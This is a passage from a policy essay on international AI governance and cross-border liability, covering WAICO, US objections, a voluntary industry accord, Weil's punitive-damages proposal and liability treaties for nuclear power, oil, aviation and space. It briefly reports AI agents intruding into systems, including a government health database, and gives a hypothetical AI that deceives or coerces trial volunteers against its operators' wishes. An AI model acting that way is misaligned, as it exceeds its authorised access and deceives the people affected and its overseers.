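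The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among them. Kazakhstan's president also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, so at least one government supports both. Apart from China, none of the founders named in these reports has a leading frontier AI developer.

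#### What the agreement provides

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as following the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organization's objectives.

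These aims don't make clear whether WAICO will oversee anyone, since "global governance" could mean binding rules or an annual conference. The accounts published by Xinhua and in China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) mention no power to inspect a company, set a compulsory standard or settle a dispute, and they don't give the voting rules. African and Asian states could outvote China if each member has one vote and a majority decides, but if decisions require consensus, any member, however small, could block them.

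The same accounts do not give the number of ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. They call the signatories founding members, but a signature usually expresses an intention to join, and most states must then ratify. The agreement may still take effect quickly. China and 32 other states signed a treaty in Hong Kong in May 2025 to create an International Organization for Mediation, which opened that October after only a few of them had ratified.

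#### What Huang wants it to become

Eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, proposed a much more ambitious plan for the organization than the agreement in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang wants WAICO to have authority to set binding safety standards for high-risk civilian AI, monitor whether members comply and resolve disputes between them.

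Huang argues that separate national rules let developers move to the country with the weakest ones, confuse companies that work in several countries, and leave some systems with no regulator at all. An organization in which states have equal standing would also give poorer countries influence they lack in smaller groups. Huang accepts that such bodies are slow and often deadlocked. The plan therefore starts with a framework convention and adds duties through protocols, as Singapore's idea does. One protocol would create a facility for evaluating frontier models and another would create a pool of shared computing power, each with its own voting rules. An advisory council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice.

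Huang also draws on the International Space Station, whose partners have agreed not to sue one another for damage. This cross-waiver of liability makes the legal position clear because each partner knows in advance that it will bear its own losses. It could suit a joint research project between states, but it would be a poor model for harm to the public, since people outside the project have not agreed to give up their claims and may be unable to bear the loss.

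#### Arguments for and against

The Chinese government presents WAICO as a response to what developing countries want. Its foreign ministry said the aim was to spread the benefits of AI and close the gap between countries with AI and those without it, China Daily reported. This is a reasonable offer to governments that the rich countries' initiatives left out. WAICO, as its founders present it, looks more like the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described, which would widen access to AI, than like their Governance Organization.

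The case against the World AI Cooperation Organization resembles the Chinese case against American-led standards. China proposed the organization, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among the known founders, so an American official could expect its rules and technical help to favor Chinese companies. Two sets of standards could also let developers choose the easier one.

WAICO is not part of the UN, though its supporters can point out that it invokes the UN Charter and that Guterres attended the signing. At Bridgetown he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body in which the whole world has a seat. WAICO has 29 signatories, about 15 percent of the UN's membership. The two could still divide the work, with WAICO providing equipment and training while the UN hosts negotiations on safety.

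A country's membership in WAICO would so far change very little for an injured person. The patient in Tran's example lives in Southeast Asia and might well be a citizen of Indonesia or Laos, both founders of the organization. But WAICO's stated aims do not include a right to compensation, and the developer is in California, outside its membership.

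## The case against a new central body

The US government opposes giving any international body authority over AI. Other critics want stricter rules than the government does but doubt that a new central institution is the way to get them. Some think existing law already covers most of the harm, some prefer several modest institutions to one powerful one, and others would leave much of the work to lawsuits.

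### Sovereignty and competition

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration objected that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. The administration would rather set standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American technology, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the US think tank CSIS. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

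Kratsios explained why five months later in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He thinks that centralizing control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He also said that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a warning, because he believes it could have brought abundance if countries had not abandoned it. He said international efforts can be "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination." He wanted countries to update their existing rules for each sector and use of AI, and he offered poorer countries loans and technical volunteers to help them adopt American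 systems.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also sees AI as a race with China that can have only one winner. A week after the speech, he explained his reluctance to cooperate much with Beijing by saying, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

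The country that leads in AI gives up the most by agreeing to slow down, and it has the most secrets for foreign inspectors to learn. Under MIRI's draft treaty, China could veto a training run in Texas that American law allowed. American voters could not remove an international agency's council the way they can remove a president whose AI policy they dislike.

The best reply is that people abroad have no vote on American policy either. On September 23, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can regulate how its own hospitals use AI, but such rules do little about an agent that a company runs in another country. An agreement that gave Australia some say over testing in California would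 add to its self-determination.

The competition argument also assumes that only the United States would slow down. A treaty would bind China as well, and China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). If both countries stopped at the same point, the American lead could survive. The harder it would be for Washington to verify that China had stopped, the stronger the objection.

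The heads of two leading American companies disagree with their government. On the day of the Australian disclosure, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for common standards. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Kratsios replied at the same meeting that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, 2026).

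National control does not remove the danger of abuse that Kratsios described. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Trump responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by naming him and citing the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An international agency could also abuse its power, but a company's home government already has much of the power Kratsios fears.

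American practice is also more flexible than the speeches suggest. The United States accepts arrangements for exchanging information with other governments, as long as they have no authority over it. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with allies on some security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). CAISI also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes.

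### The September agreement with company leaders

At home, the administration's alternative is self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, and to give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. An independent auditor will assess these controls, and a committee of each company's board will review the reports.

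The accord on AI standards that top tech firms signed is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories wrote that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. In the meantime, Trump expects the companies to police one another because a serious failure would put their businesses at risk (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

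The accord's main advantage is speed. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and for outside evaluators with full access, and the companies signed 17 days later, faster than any treaty could have moved. Outside audits would also be an improvement at any company that does not yet have them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open.

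The government has announced no penalty for a board that ignores its auditor. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face intrusion, while executives pushed for faster testing. A board committee might have backed the staff, or it might also have wanted faster testing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned whether the labs' intentions match the public interest and warned that such incidents will have greater consequences as models improve.

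The accord gives foreign governments little to rely on. It has no Chinese signatories, and its announced steps do not include compensating anyone. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the US government had also kept private the rules of its earlier voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Australia's health ministry cannot judge whether a review was thorough without knowing what the reviewers looked for.

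### Relying on existing law

Hacking was illegal before AI agents could do it, and health regulators already dealt with medical devices that injure patients. A regulator with decades of experience in medicines or aircraft knows which failures kill people, and it can add AI to its existing rules faster than states can set up a new agency without that experience. International law also covers some uses of AI already, since the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop biological weapons whether or not AI helps design them.

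Lawsuits over AI liability are already reaching the courts. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. They rely on a California law against unauthorized access to computers and argue that the models' autonomy is no defense. If they win, the ruling will clarify some of the duties of developers everywhere without any new institution.

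Large markets can also spread their rules abroad. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explained how the EU does this without other countries' agreement. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. If making a separate version for Europe costs more than it saves, the company follows those rules everywhere. Microsoft, for example, extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide in 2018. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

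Whether a rule in the AI Act spreads this way depends on what it requires. A developer normally trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so a duty to assess risks during training also protects people outside the EU. But a company can add a warning or a filter for European users only, or keep a product out of Europe. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty, and in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

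A law can apply to AI without anyone knowing how, which weakens the argument. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots, according to Duball. A patient with one lawyer is unlikely to know either, because national liability law still leaves many questions open.

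Existing law also has gaps where nobody is responsible for checking. Sector regulators oversee particular uses, such as diagnosis, so an experimental model that escapes from a test may not fall under any regulator. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratories may not count as being on the EU market. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

European rules that spread to other countries make people there somewhat safer but don't compensate them if they are harmed. Tran's patient might get better advice because the developer had tested its model to European standards, but would have no claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive if the advice was wrong. The patient's government also had no say in the rules, so relying on Brussels raises the same objection about self-determination that Kratsios makes to an international body.

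### Several institutions instead of one

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international institutions to work out what states gain and lose by centralising authority. A central body is efficient and coherent. It can keep its rules on testing consistent with its rules on trade, and a small state has to staff only one set of meetings. It also has more political weight, so powerful states and companies find it harder to ignore.

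Putting oversight in one central body would slow agreement, because negotiations take longer as more states and issues enter them. In 1947, 23 countries finished a round of tariff talks within months, while the round that began in 1986, with more than 120 countries, took over seven years. A single failure can also disable a centralized system. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, leaving it unable to hear new cases from December 2019. An AI body designed around one measure of danger, such as training compute, could fail if that measure stopped tracking danger.

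Companies can capture oversight more easily when they have only one institution to influence. In 2000 a committee of experts found that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization's efforts against smoking. AI companies would also have the advantage of their expertise.

A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules deter states from joining. Cihon and his co-authors thought a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than having no central body.

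Later writers describe the alternative as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a regime complex can adapt better than a single treaty because states can move ahead on one issue while stuck on another. In *Global AI Governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues applied the idea to AI, arguing that rivalry between states makes a strong new central body unlikely and that strengthening existing institutions is more promising.

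The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as already operating at three scales in September 2026: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and UN processes open to all countries. The United States and China can use their channel to handle an emergency that neither would discuss in front of 190 other governments. AI safety institutes can compare tests, and the UN panel can publish evidence. If the United States left one of these arrangements, the others could continue.

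The main reply is that the existing institutions are weak even when taken together. None of them can order a developer to open its records, and another advisory forum would not change that. A company or government can also choose the least demanding forum, and poorer states struggle to follow them all. Keohane and Victor themselves warned that a regime complex can become incoherent.

Some of these problems could be fixed without a central authority. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua. Each institution could adopt the same definition and keep its independence.

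Overlap is easier to defend for safety than for liability. Two institutes that test the same model in different ways may catch more failures than one would, but if two treaties had different rules on who pays, a victim would be less certain than before.

### Weil's proposal for lawsuits without a regulator

Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, has the most developed plan for using the courts to make AI developers careful. Ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe, because a company that causes $10 trillion of harm would go bankrupt long before it had paid, and if the harm is bad enough, no court may be left to hear the case.

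In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk in advance, when their systems cause smaller accidents. If an AI system causes an injury that the developer can pay for, and the same kind of failure could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the risk of that catastrophe. The victim would not have to show malice or recklessness, which American courts usually require for punitive damages. Weil would also hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

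In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. The injuries are limited, but the system has shown that it will act against its operators' wishes to reach a goal. A more capable system with the same flaw could do far more damage.

The calculation is simple if a court knows the numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, and *n* the number of smaller, related accidents that the developer should expect to pay for. The punitive damages in each case are then

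*D* = *pH* / *n*

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and the harm would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. If there were four related accidents, the developer would pay $25 million in punitive damages for each, on top of ordinary compensation. A safety measure that halved both the chance of catastrophe and the number of accidents would save the developer $50 million in expected punitive damages, so it would be worth buying for any price below that.

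Liability has an advantage over regulation because no official has to decide which safety measure works. The developer, which knows its model best, has a reason to find the cheapest effective one. Liability also gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that a regulator might miss because nobody outside the company has thought of them.

But the court has to estimate *p*, and experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by much more than a factor of ten. The plan also depends on smaller accidents coming first, because nobody would ever pay if the first serious failure were the catastrophe. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be acceptable under the Constitution, and in the example, a victim with $1 million in losses would receive 25 times that amount. Insurers are also now trying to exclude this kind of harm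 from their coverage.

The plan is even weaker when the accidents happen in different countries. Suppose only one of the four happens in the United States, and the other three victims sue at home, in countries whose courts do not award punitive damages. The developer would expect to pay $25 million for a risk worth $100 million. An American court could make up the difference by awarding $100 million in the one case it hears, but that would be 100 times the victim's losses. The foreign victims could sue in California instead, if a judge there agreed to hear their cases.

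A victim may be unable to collect an award from a developer abroad. German and Japanese courts generally refuse to enforce the punitive part of an American judgment, and the Hague Judgments Convention allows its members to do the same. A Chinese developer with no assets in the United States could ignore the award. If Weil's rule applied only in the United States, it would also give developers a reason to move elsewhere. A tort system strong enough to deter a catastrophe would therefore need some agreement between countries, at least on enforcing each other's judgments.

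### Any body, or only a powerful one

Only the American objection is to international governance itself. Kratsios rejects strong institutions because they override national choices and weak ones because they are symbolic, although his government takes part in arrangements to exchange information. People who argue from existing law oppose any new institution that would write or enforce rules, since it would duplicate what courts and regulators already do, but they could still accept a scientific panel.

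Supporters of a regime complex argue only against a single powerful body, and they may want more international institutions than exist today. Weil's proposal makes an international regulator less necessary, but the proposal would need a treaty on liability to work across borders.

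## What liability treaties achieved in nuclear power, shipping, aviation and space

States have negotiated liability treaties for several industries whose accidents can injure people in other countries. The best of these settle most of the questions that Tran's patient faces: who pays, what a victim must prove, which court decides and where the money comes from. Others took decades to enter into force or never did.

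### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because an accident could cost more than they owned. Tran writes that insurers could not predict the damage, and the federal government did not want to accept unlimited liability for private businesses. Congress resolved this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators had to buy private insurance, and the government promised to cover damage beyond it, up to a limit.

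Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Today the operator of a large commercial reactor must have $500 million in insurance or similar security. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. With 94 reactors, the total in millions of dollars is

500 + 94 × 158.026 ≈ 15,350

or about $15.35 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

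Western European countries wanted common rules that would work across borders and adopted the Paris Convention in 1960. The Vienna Convention, which is open to every state, followed in 1963. Both use the same principles, which an industry body for nuclear transport explains in WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026):

- Strict liability: victims must prove that the accident caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless.
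- Channeling: only the operator of the nuclear installation is liable, so victims cannot sue its suppliers.
- Compulsory cover: the operator must have insurance or other financial security.
- A single forum: the courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims, and other member states enforce their judgments.
- Limits: most countries cap the operator's liability. Claims expire after a fixed period, which is at least 10 years and, for injuries under the newer treaties, 30.

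Suppose a pump fails at a French reactor and radiation contaminates a dairy farm in Belgium. The farmer sues the French operator in a French court and has to show that the radiation came from the reactor, but not why the pump failed or who made it.

Germany and Austria objected to channeling while states were drafting the Paris Convention. Tran reports that they worried it put efficient compensation ahead of justice, because a negligent supplier would not be liable to victims. But suppliers value that protection highly. After India passed a law in 2010 that let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there for years.

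#### How the layers of cover add up

Most members of the Paris Convention also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money. Under the current rules, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the operator's financial security provides at least €700 million, the country where the reactor stands adds €500 million, and all the members together add €300 million.

| Who pays | Maximum | Accident costing €1 billion | Accident costing €2 billion |
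|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | €700 million | €700 million | €700 million |
| Country with the reactor | €500 million | €300 million | €500 million |
| All member countries | €300 million | Nothing | €300 million |
| Not covered by the layers | | Nothing | €500 million |

Whether victims would lose the last €500 million depends on the country. France caps the operator's liability at €700 million, so victims there would need extra help from the government. Germany has no cap and requires €2.5 billion in security from its nuclear power plant operators. Finland has no cap for damage inside Finland but limits the operator's liability for damage abroad to €1.2 billion.

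These amounts were once far smaller. The earlier version of the Paris Convention required about €6 million from the operator, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* (2021). Members agreed on the increase in 2004, but it did not take effect until 2022.

Even the new sums are small compared with the worst accidents. Japan belonged to no liability convention when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011, but its national law already made the operator, Tepco, strictly liable without a cap. Tepco had security of 120 billion yen and has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, over 80 times as much. It could pay this only because the government provided the money through a special fund. Victims knew whom to claim from because the law channeled liability to the operator, but their compensation depended more on the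 state's willingness to pay than on insurance.

#### Victims whom the treaties miss

The nuclear treaties protect a foreign victim only if the victim's country and the reactor's country share a treaty, or if the reactor's country extends its cover to victims outside the treaty. Otherwise, WNTI warns, courts must decide which court has jurisdiction, which law applies and who is liable, as they do for AI.

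The Chernobyl accident in 1986 exposed this problem. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, and it paid nothing to farmers in other countries who lost crops and livestock. Some of the farmers' own governments compensated them. In 1988, states adopted the Joint Protocol, which links the two conventions. If both countries have joined the protocol, a victim in a Paris Convention country can claim compensation for an accident in a Vienna Convention country, and vice versa.

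But many countries have not joined the Joint Protocol. Russia belongs only to the Vienna Convention, and one of its largest nuclear plants is on the Gulf of Finland. If that plant had an accident, an Estonian farmer would have a claim under the Vienna Convention because Estonia belongs to it too. Finland belongs to the Paris Convention and the Joint Protocol, but that does not help a Finnish farmer unless Russia also joins the Protocol.

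States adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) in 1997 to bring all these countries under one treaty. It took effect in 2015 and covered about 180 power reactors by September 2023, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2023). Its 12 members include the United States, Japan, India, Canada and Britain. They must make at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR) available for an accident, or about $430 million at the mid-2026 exchange rate. The SDR is an International Monetary Fund unit based on several currencies. A shared international fund would add another 118 million SDR, or about $170 million.

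Members of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation have tried to make joining cheaper for countries without reactors. In January 2026, they agreed that these countries should no longer pay into the shared fund after an accident. This would reduce the fund by only about £4,000, according to the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). Even so, the change takes effect only when all 12 members have ratified it.

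China, South Korea, Pakistan, South Africa and Taiwan have power reactors but belong to none of these conventions, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table. The table does not list Iran, which has also built a power reactor. China, South Korea and South Africa have similar principles in their national laws, which would help domestic victims. But a Japanese fishing company that lost its catch after a Korean accident would have no treaty to rely on, even though Japan belongs to the CSC. China's entry in the table, which dates from 2011, lists a cap of 300 million yuan for the operator and another 800 million from the state.

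No major accident has yet tested the conventions, because none has happened in a member state. They make the law much clearer between members, but nobody knows how well one country's courts would handle hundreds of thousands of foreign claims.

### Oil spills

The oil treaties have a much longer record of payments. In 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England and polluted British and French beaches. The ship flew the Liberian flag, its owner was a company in Bermuda, and neither the British nor the French government could easily recover its costs. States responded with two treaties, one making shipowners liable and another creating a compensation fund. They adopted the current versions in 1992.

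Under these rules, the owner of a tanker is strictly liable for oil pollution up to a cap that depends on the ship's size. The owner loses the cap only if it caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. Larger tankers must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. If the owner's capped liability does not cover the damage, the 1992 Fund pays the rest, up to a total of 203 million SDR. Countries can also join a Supplementary Fund, which raises the limit to 750 million SDR.

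For a ship of between 5,000 and 140,000 gross tons, the owner's cap is 4.51 million SDR plus 631 SDR for each ton above 5,000. A 60,000-ton tanker therefore has a cap of

4,510,000 + 631 × 55,000 ≈ 39.2 million SDR

If its spill caused 300 million SDR of damage, the owner would pay 39.2 million and the 1992 Fund 163.8 million. The Supplementary Fund would pay the remaining 97 million if the polluted country belonged to it. If not, the victims would share the 203 million from the owner and the 1992 Fund.

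Companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil by sea in a year finance both funds. Importers in India, Japan and South Korea received over a third of the oil that counted for the 1992 Fund in 2024. Between 1978 and the end of 2025, the funds dealt with more than 150 incidents and paid £823 million, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The 1992 Fund then had 123 member states and the Supplementary Fund had 34. No spill has yet required money from the Supplementary Fund.

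#### How the funds handle claims

The system can pay people whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. In February 2023, the tanker *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines and polluted fishing grounds. The 1992 Fund and the ship's insurer opened a joint claims office and registered 40,842 claims, most from the fishing industry. By the end of 2025, 36,873 had received a payment, and the Fund had paid 2.4 billion pesos, or about $40 million.

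The Fund can also pay when nobody can find the polluter. In February 2024, an uninsured barge, the *Gulfstream*, capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,650 tons of oil. Investigators still do not know who owned it or where it was registered. In May 2024, Angola detained the *Solo Creed*, the tug that had been towing the barge, for entering restricted zones around oil fields, but the tug escaped that November. By the end of 2025, the Fund had paid claimants almost 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars, or about US$6.5 million.

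That was possible because the Fund's cover depends on where the damage occurs. Trinidad and Tobago was a member, so its residents could claim regardless of the barge's flag. Victims of a nuclear accident can usually claim under a treaty only if the country with the reactor has also joined one.

Some cases have also been slow and disputed. In 2018, the *Bow Jubail* spilled about 217 tons of fuel oil in the port of Rotterdam. It was not carrying oil as cargo, and Dutch courts spent years deciding whether it counted as a "ship" under the treaty. By the end of 2025, the Fund's experts had assessed only 20 of the 44 claims. The caps caused a larger dispute after the *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002. About €171 million was available for losses that Spanish courts later put at more than €1.5 billion, and Spain spent years trying to make the ship's London insurer pay more. The Supplementary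 Fund was partly a response to that shortfall.

At the end of 2025, 30 of the Fund's members had not submitted all their required reports on oil imports, and the Dominican Republic's were missing for 26 years. The Fund can delay payments to the government of a country that falls two years behind, but it still pays private victims there.

The growing fleet of old tankers that carry Russian oil despite sanctions is a newer threat. Their insurance may be worthless, and sanctions may prevent even a genuine insurer from paying. Delegates worried in November 2025 that the Fund would have to cover more of the cost of a spill, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. The oil importers who finance the Fund would then bear costs left by shipowners who ignored the rules.

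The United States has not joined the Fund and only observes its meetings. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which has its own liability rules and a national fund, and lets individual states impose stricter liability. China's membership in the 1992 Fund covers only Hong Kong.

### Air travel

The Montreal Convention of 1999 covers passengers on most international flights. It makes the airline liable if an accident kills or physically injures a passenger on board or during boarding or leaving. Compensation has two tiers:

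- Up to 151,880 SDR per passenger, the airline is liable even if it was careful. It can pay less only if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury.
- Above that amount there is no cap, but the airline can avoid paying the excess by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault.

If a passenger dies in a crash and a court values the family's loss at 400,000 SDR, the family receives 151,880 SDR whatever the cause. It also receives the other 248,120 SDR unless the airline proves one of its defenses. The Convention thus puts the burden of proof on the airline, which is best able to meet it because it has the maintenance records and employs the pilots.

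The threshold was originally 100,000 SDR. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, reviews it every five years and adjusts it for inflation. The present figure took effect on December 28, 2024, and was worth about $202,500 at the exchange rate in ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). An increase needs no new ratification and takes effect unless a majority of members object. The Convention had 140 members at the time, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's guide *Montreal Convention Liability Limits* (2024).

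The Convention also limits where families can sue. They can sue in the airline's home country, at its main place of business, where it sold the ticket or at the flight's destination. After a death or injury, they can also sue in the country where the passenger lived if the airline operates there. These places may be in five different countries, but a family and an airline can usually identify them on the day of the crash.

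The Convention governs only claims against the airline, so after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, victims' families sued Boeing in American courts under ordinary liability law. The Convention also does not cover people on the ground, whose compensation airlines and governments found harder to agree on than that of passengers. A 1952 treaty does cover them, but many major aviation countries never joined it, and a 2009 replacement has not entered into force.

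### Space

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes governments rather than companies liable. If a satellite or rocket damages something on the ground or an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay, however careful it was. If it damages another spacecraft, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. A launching state is one that launches the object, pays another to launch it, or provides the launch site or territory. Several states can therefore be liable for the same object, and the victim's government can demand the full amount from any of them.

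The Convention does not cap liability or set up a compensation fund. Under its claims procedure, an injured person needs a government to make the claim through diplomatic channels. If the two governments cannot settle within a year, either can ask for a claims commission, but its decision binds them only if both have agreed to that. No government has ever used a claims commission.

The only well-known claim concerns Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that carried a nuclear reactor. On January 24, 1978, it fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northwestern Canada. Canada spent nearly C$14 million finding and removing the debris, and claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union under both the Convention and general international law. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

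No one seriously doubted which state was responsible, and Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had made a mistake. The governments could still argue about which costs counted as damage, because the Convention defines damage as injury or loss of property and does not mention cleanup. Canada recovered roughly a fifth of what it had spent, more than three years after the crash. One settlement between governments is little evidence of how the Convention would work for a private victim.

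The Convention has had a broader effect through national law. Because governments are liable for private launches from their territory, many license launch companies and require them to have insurance. In the United States, for example, the required cover for injuries to outsiders is the largest loss that regulators consider probable, up to $500 million.

### COVID-19 vaccines

An international compensation scheme can also work without a liability treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international program called COVAX supplied vaccines to poorer countries. Manufacturers feared lawsuits over rare side effects in dozens of legal systems, while many of the people who received the vaccines had no realistic way to sue. In 2021, the World Health Organization and its partners created a no-fault scheme for 92 economies. A person seriously injured by a COVAX vaccine could apply for a lump sum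 without proving that anyone had been careless, but accepting it meant giving up the right to sue. Donors funded the scheme through a small charge on each dose.

The scheme was based on contracts with manufacturers and participating governments, so it did not have to wait for parliaments to ratify a treaty. Tran argues that this allowed a rapid rollout and that the scheme reached people in war zones and countries with weak courts, but gives no figures for claims or payments. Without those figures, the scheme is more useful as a precedent for its design than for its results.

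A no-fault scheme can still reject most claims, because applicants have to prove that the product caused their injury. By mid-2024, a comparable American program had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments and approved fewer than 100, though many were still undecided.

### Liability treaties that failed or stalled

Liability treaties work in some fields, but in at least as many others, states negotiated a treaty and then did not ratify it.

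| Treaty | Adopted | Subject | Ratifications needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention | 1993 | Activities dangerous to the environment | 3 | None; not in force |
| Convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) | 1996, revised 2010 | Chemicals, gas and other dangerous cargo at sea | 12, plus conditions on fleets and cargo | Enters into force in November 2027 |
| Basel Liability Protocol | 1999 | Trade in hazardous waste | 20 | About a dozen; not in force |
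| Kyiv Protocol | 2003 | Industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes | 16 | One, by Hungary; not in force |

The HNS Convention copies the oil system and covers more than 2,000 substances. Shipowners are strictly liable and must have insurance, and a fund financed by the companies that receive the cargo raises total compensation to a maximum of 250 million SDR. The convention stalled because states could not agree on a workable way to count the cargo and collect contributions, especially for liquefied natural gas, according to a lawyer's account in *Malta and the HNS Convention* (The Malta Independent, 2026).

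A 2010 protocol addressed these problems, but it took another 16 years for enough states to join. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified in April 2026, bringing the total to 12. The treaty will take effect on November 29, 2027, according to *HNS treaty to enter into force in 2027* (2026) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. By then, 31 years will have passed since states adopted the original text.

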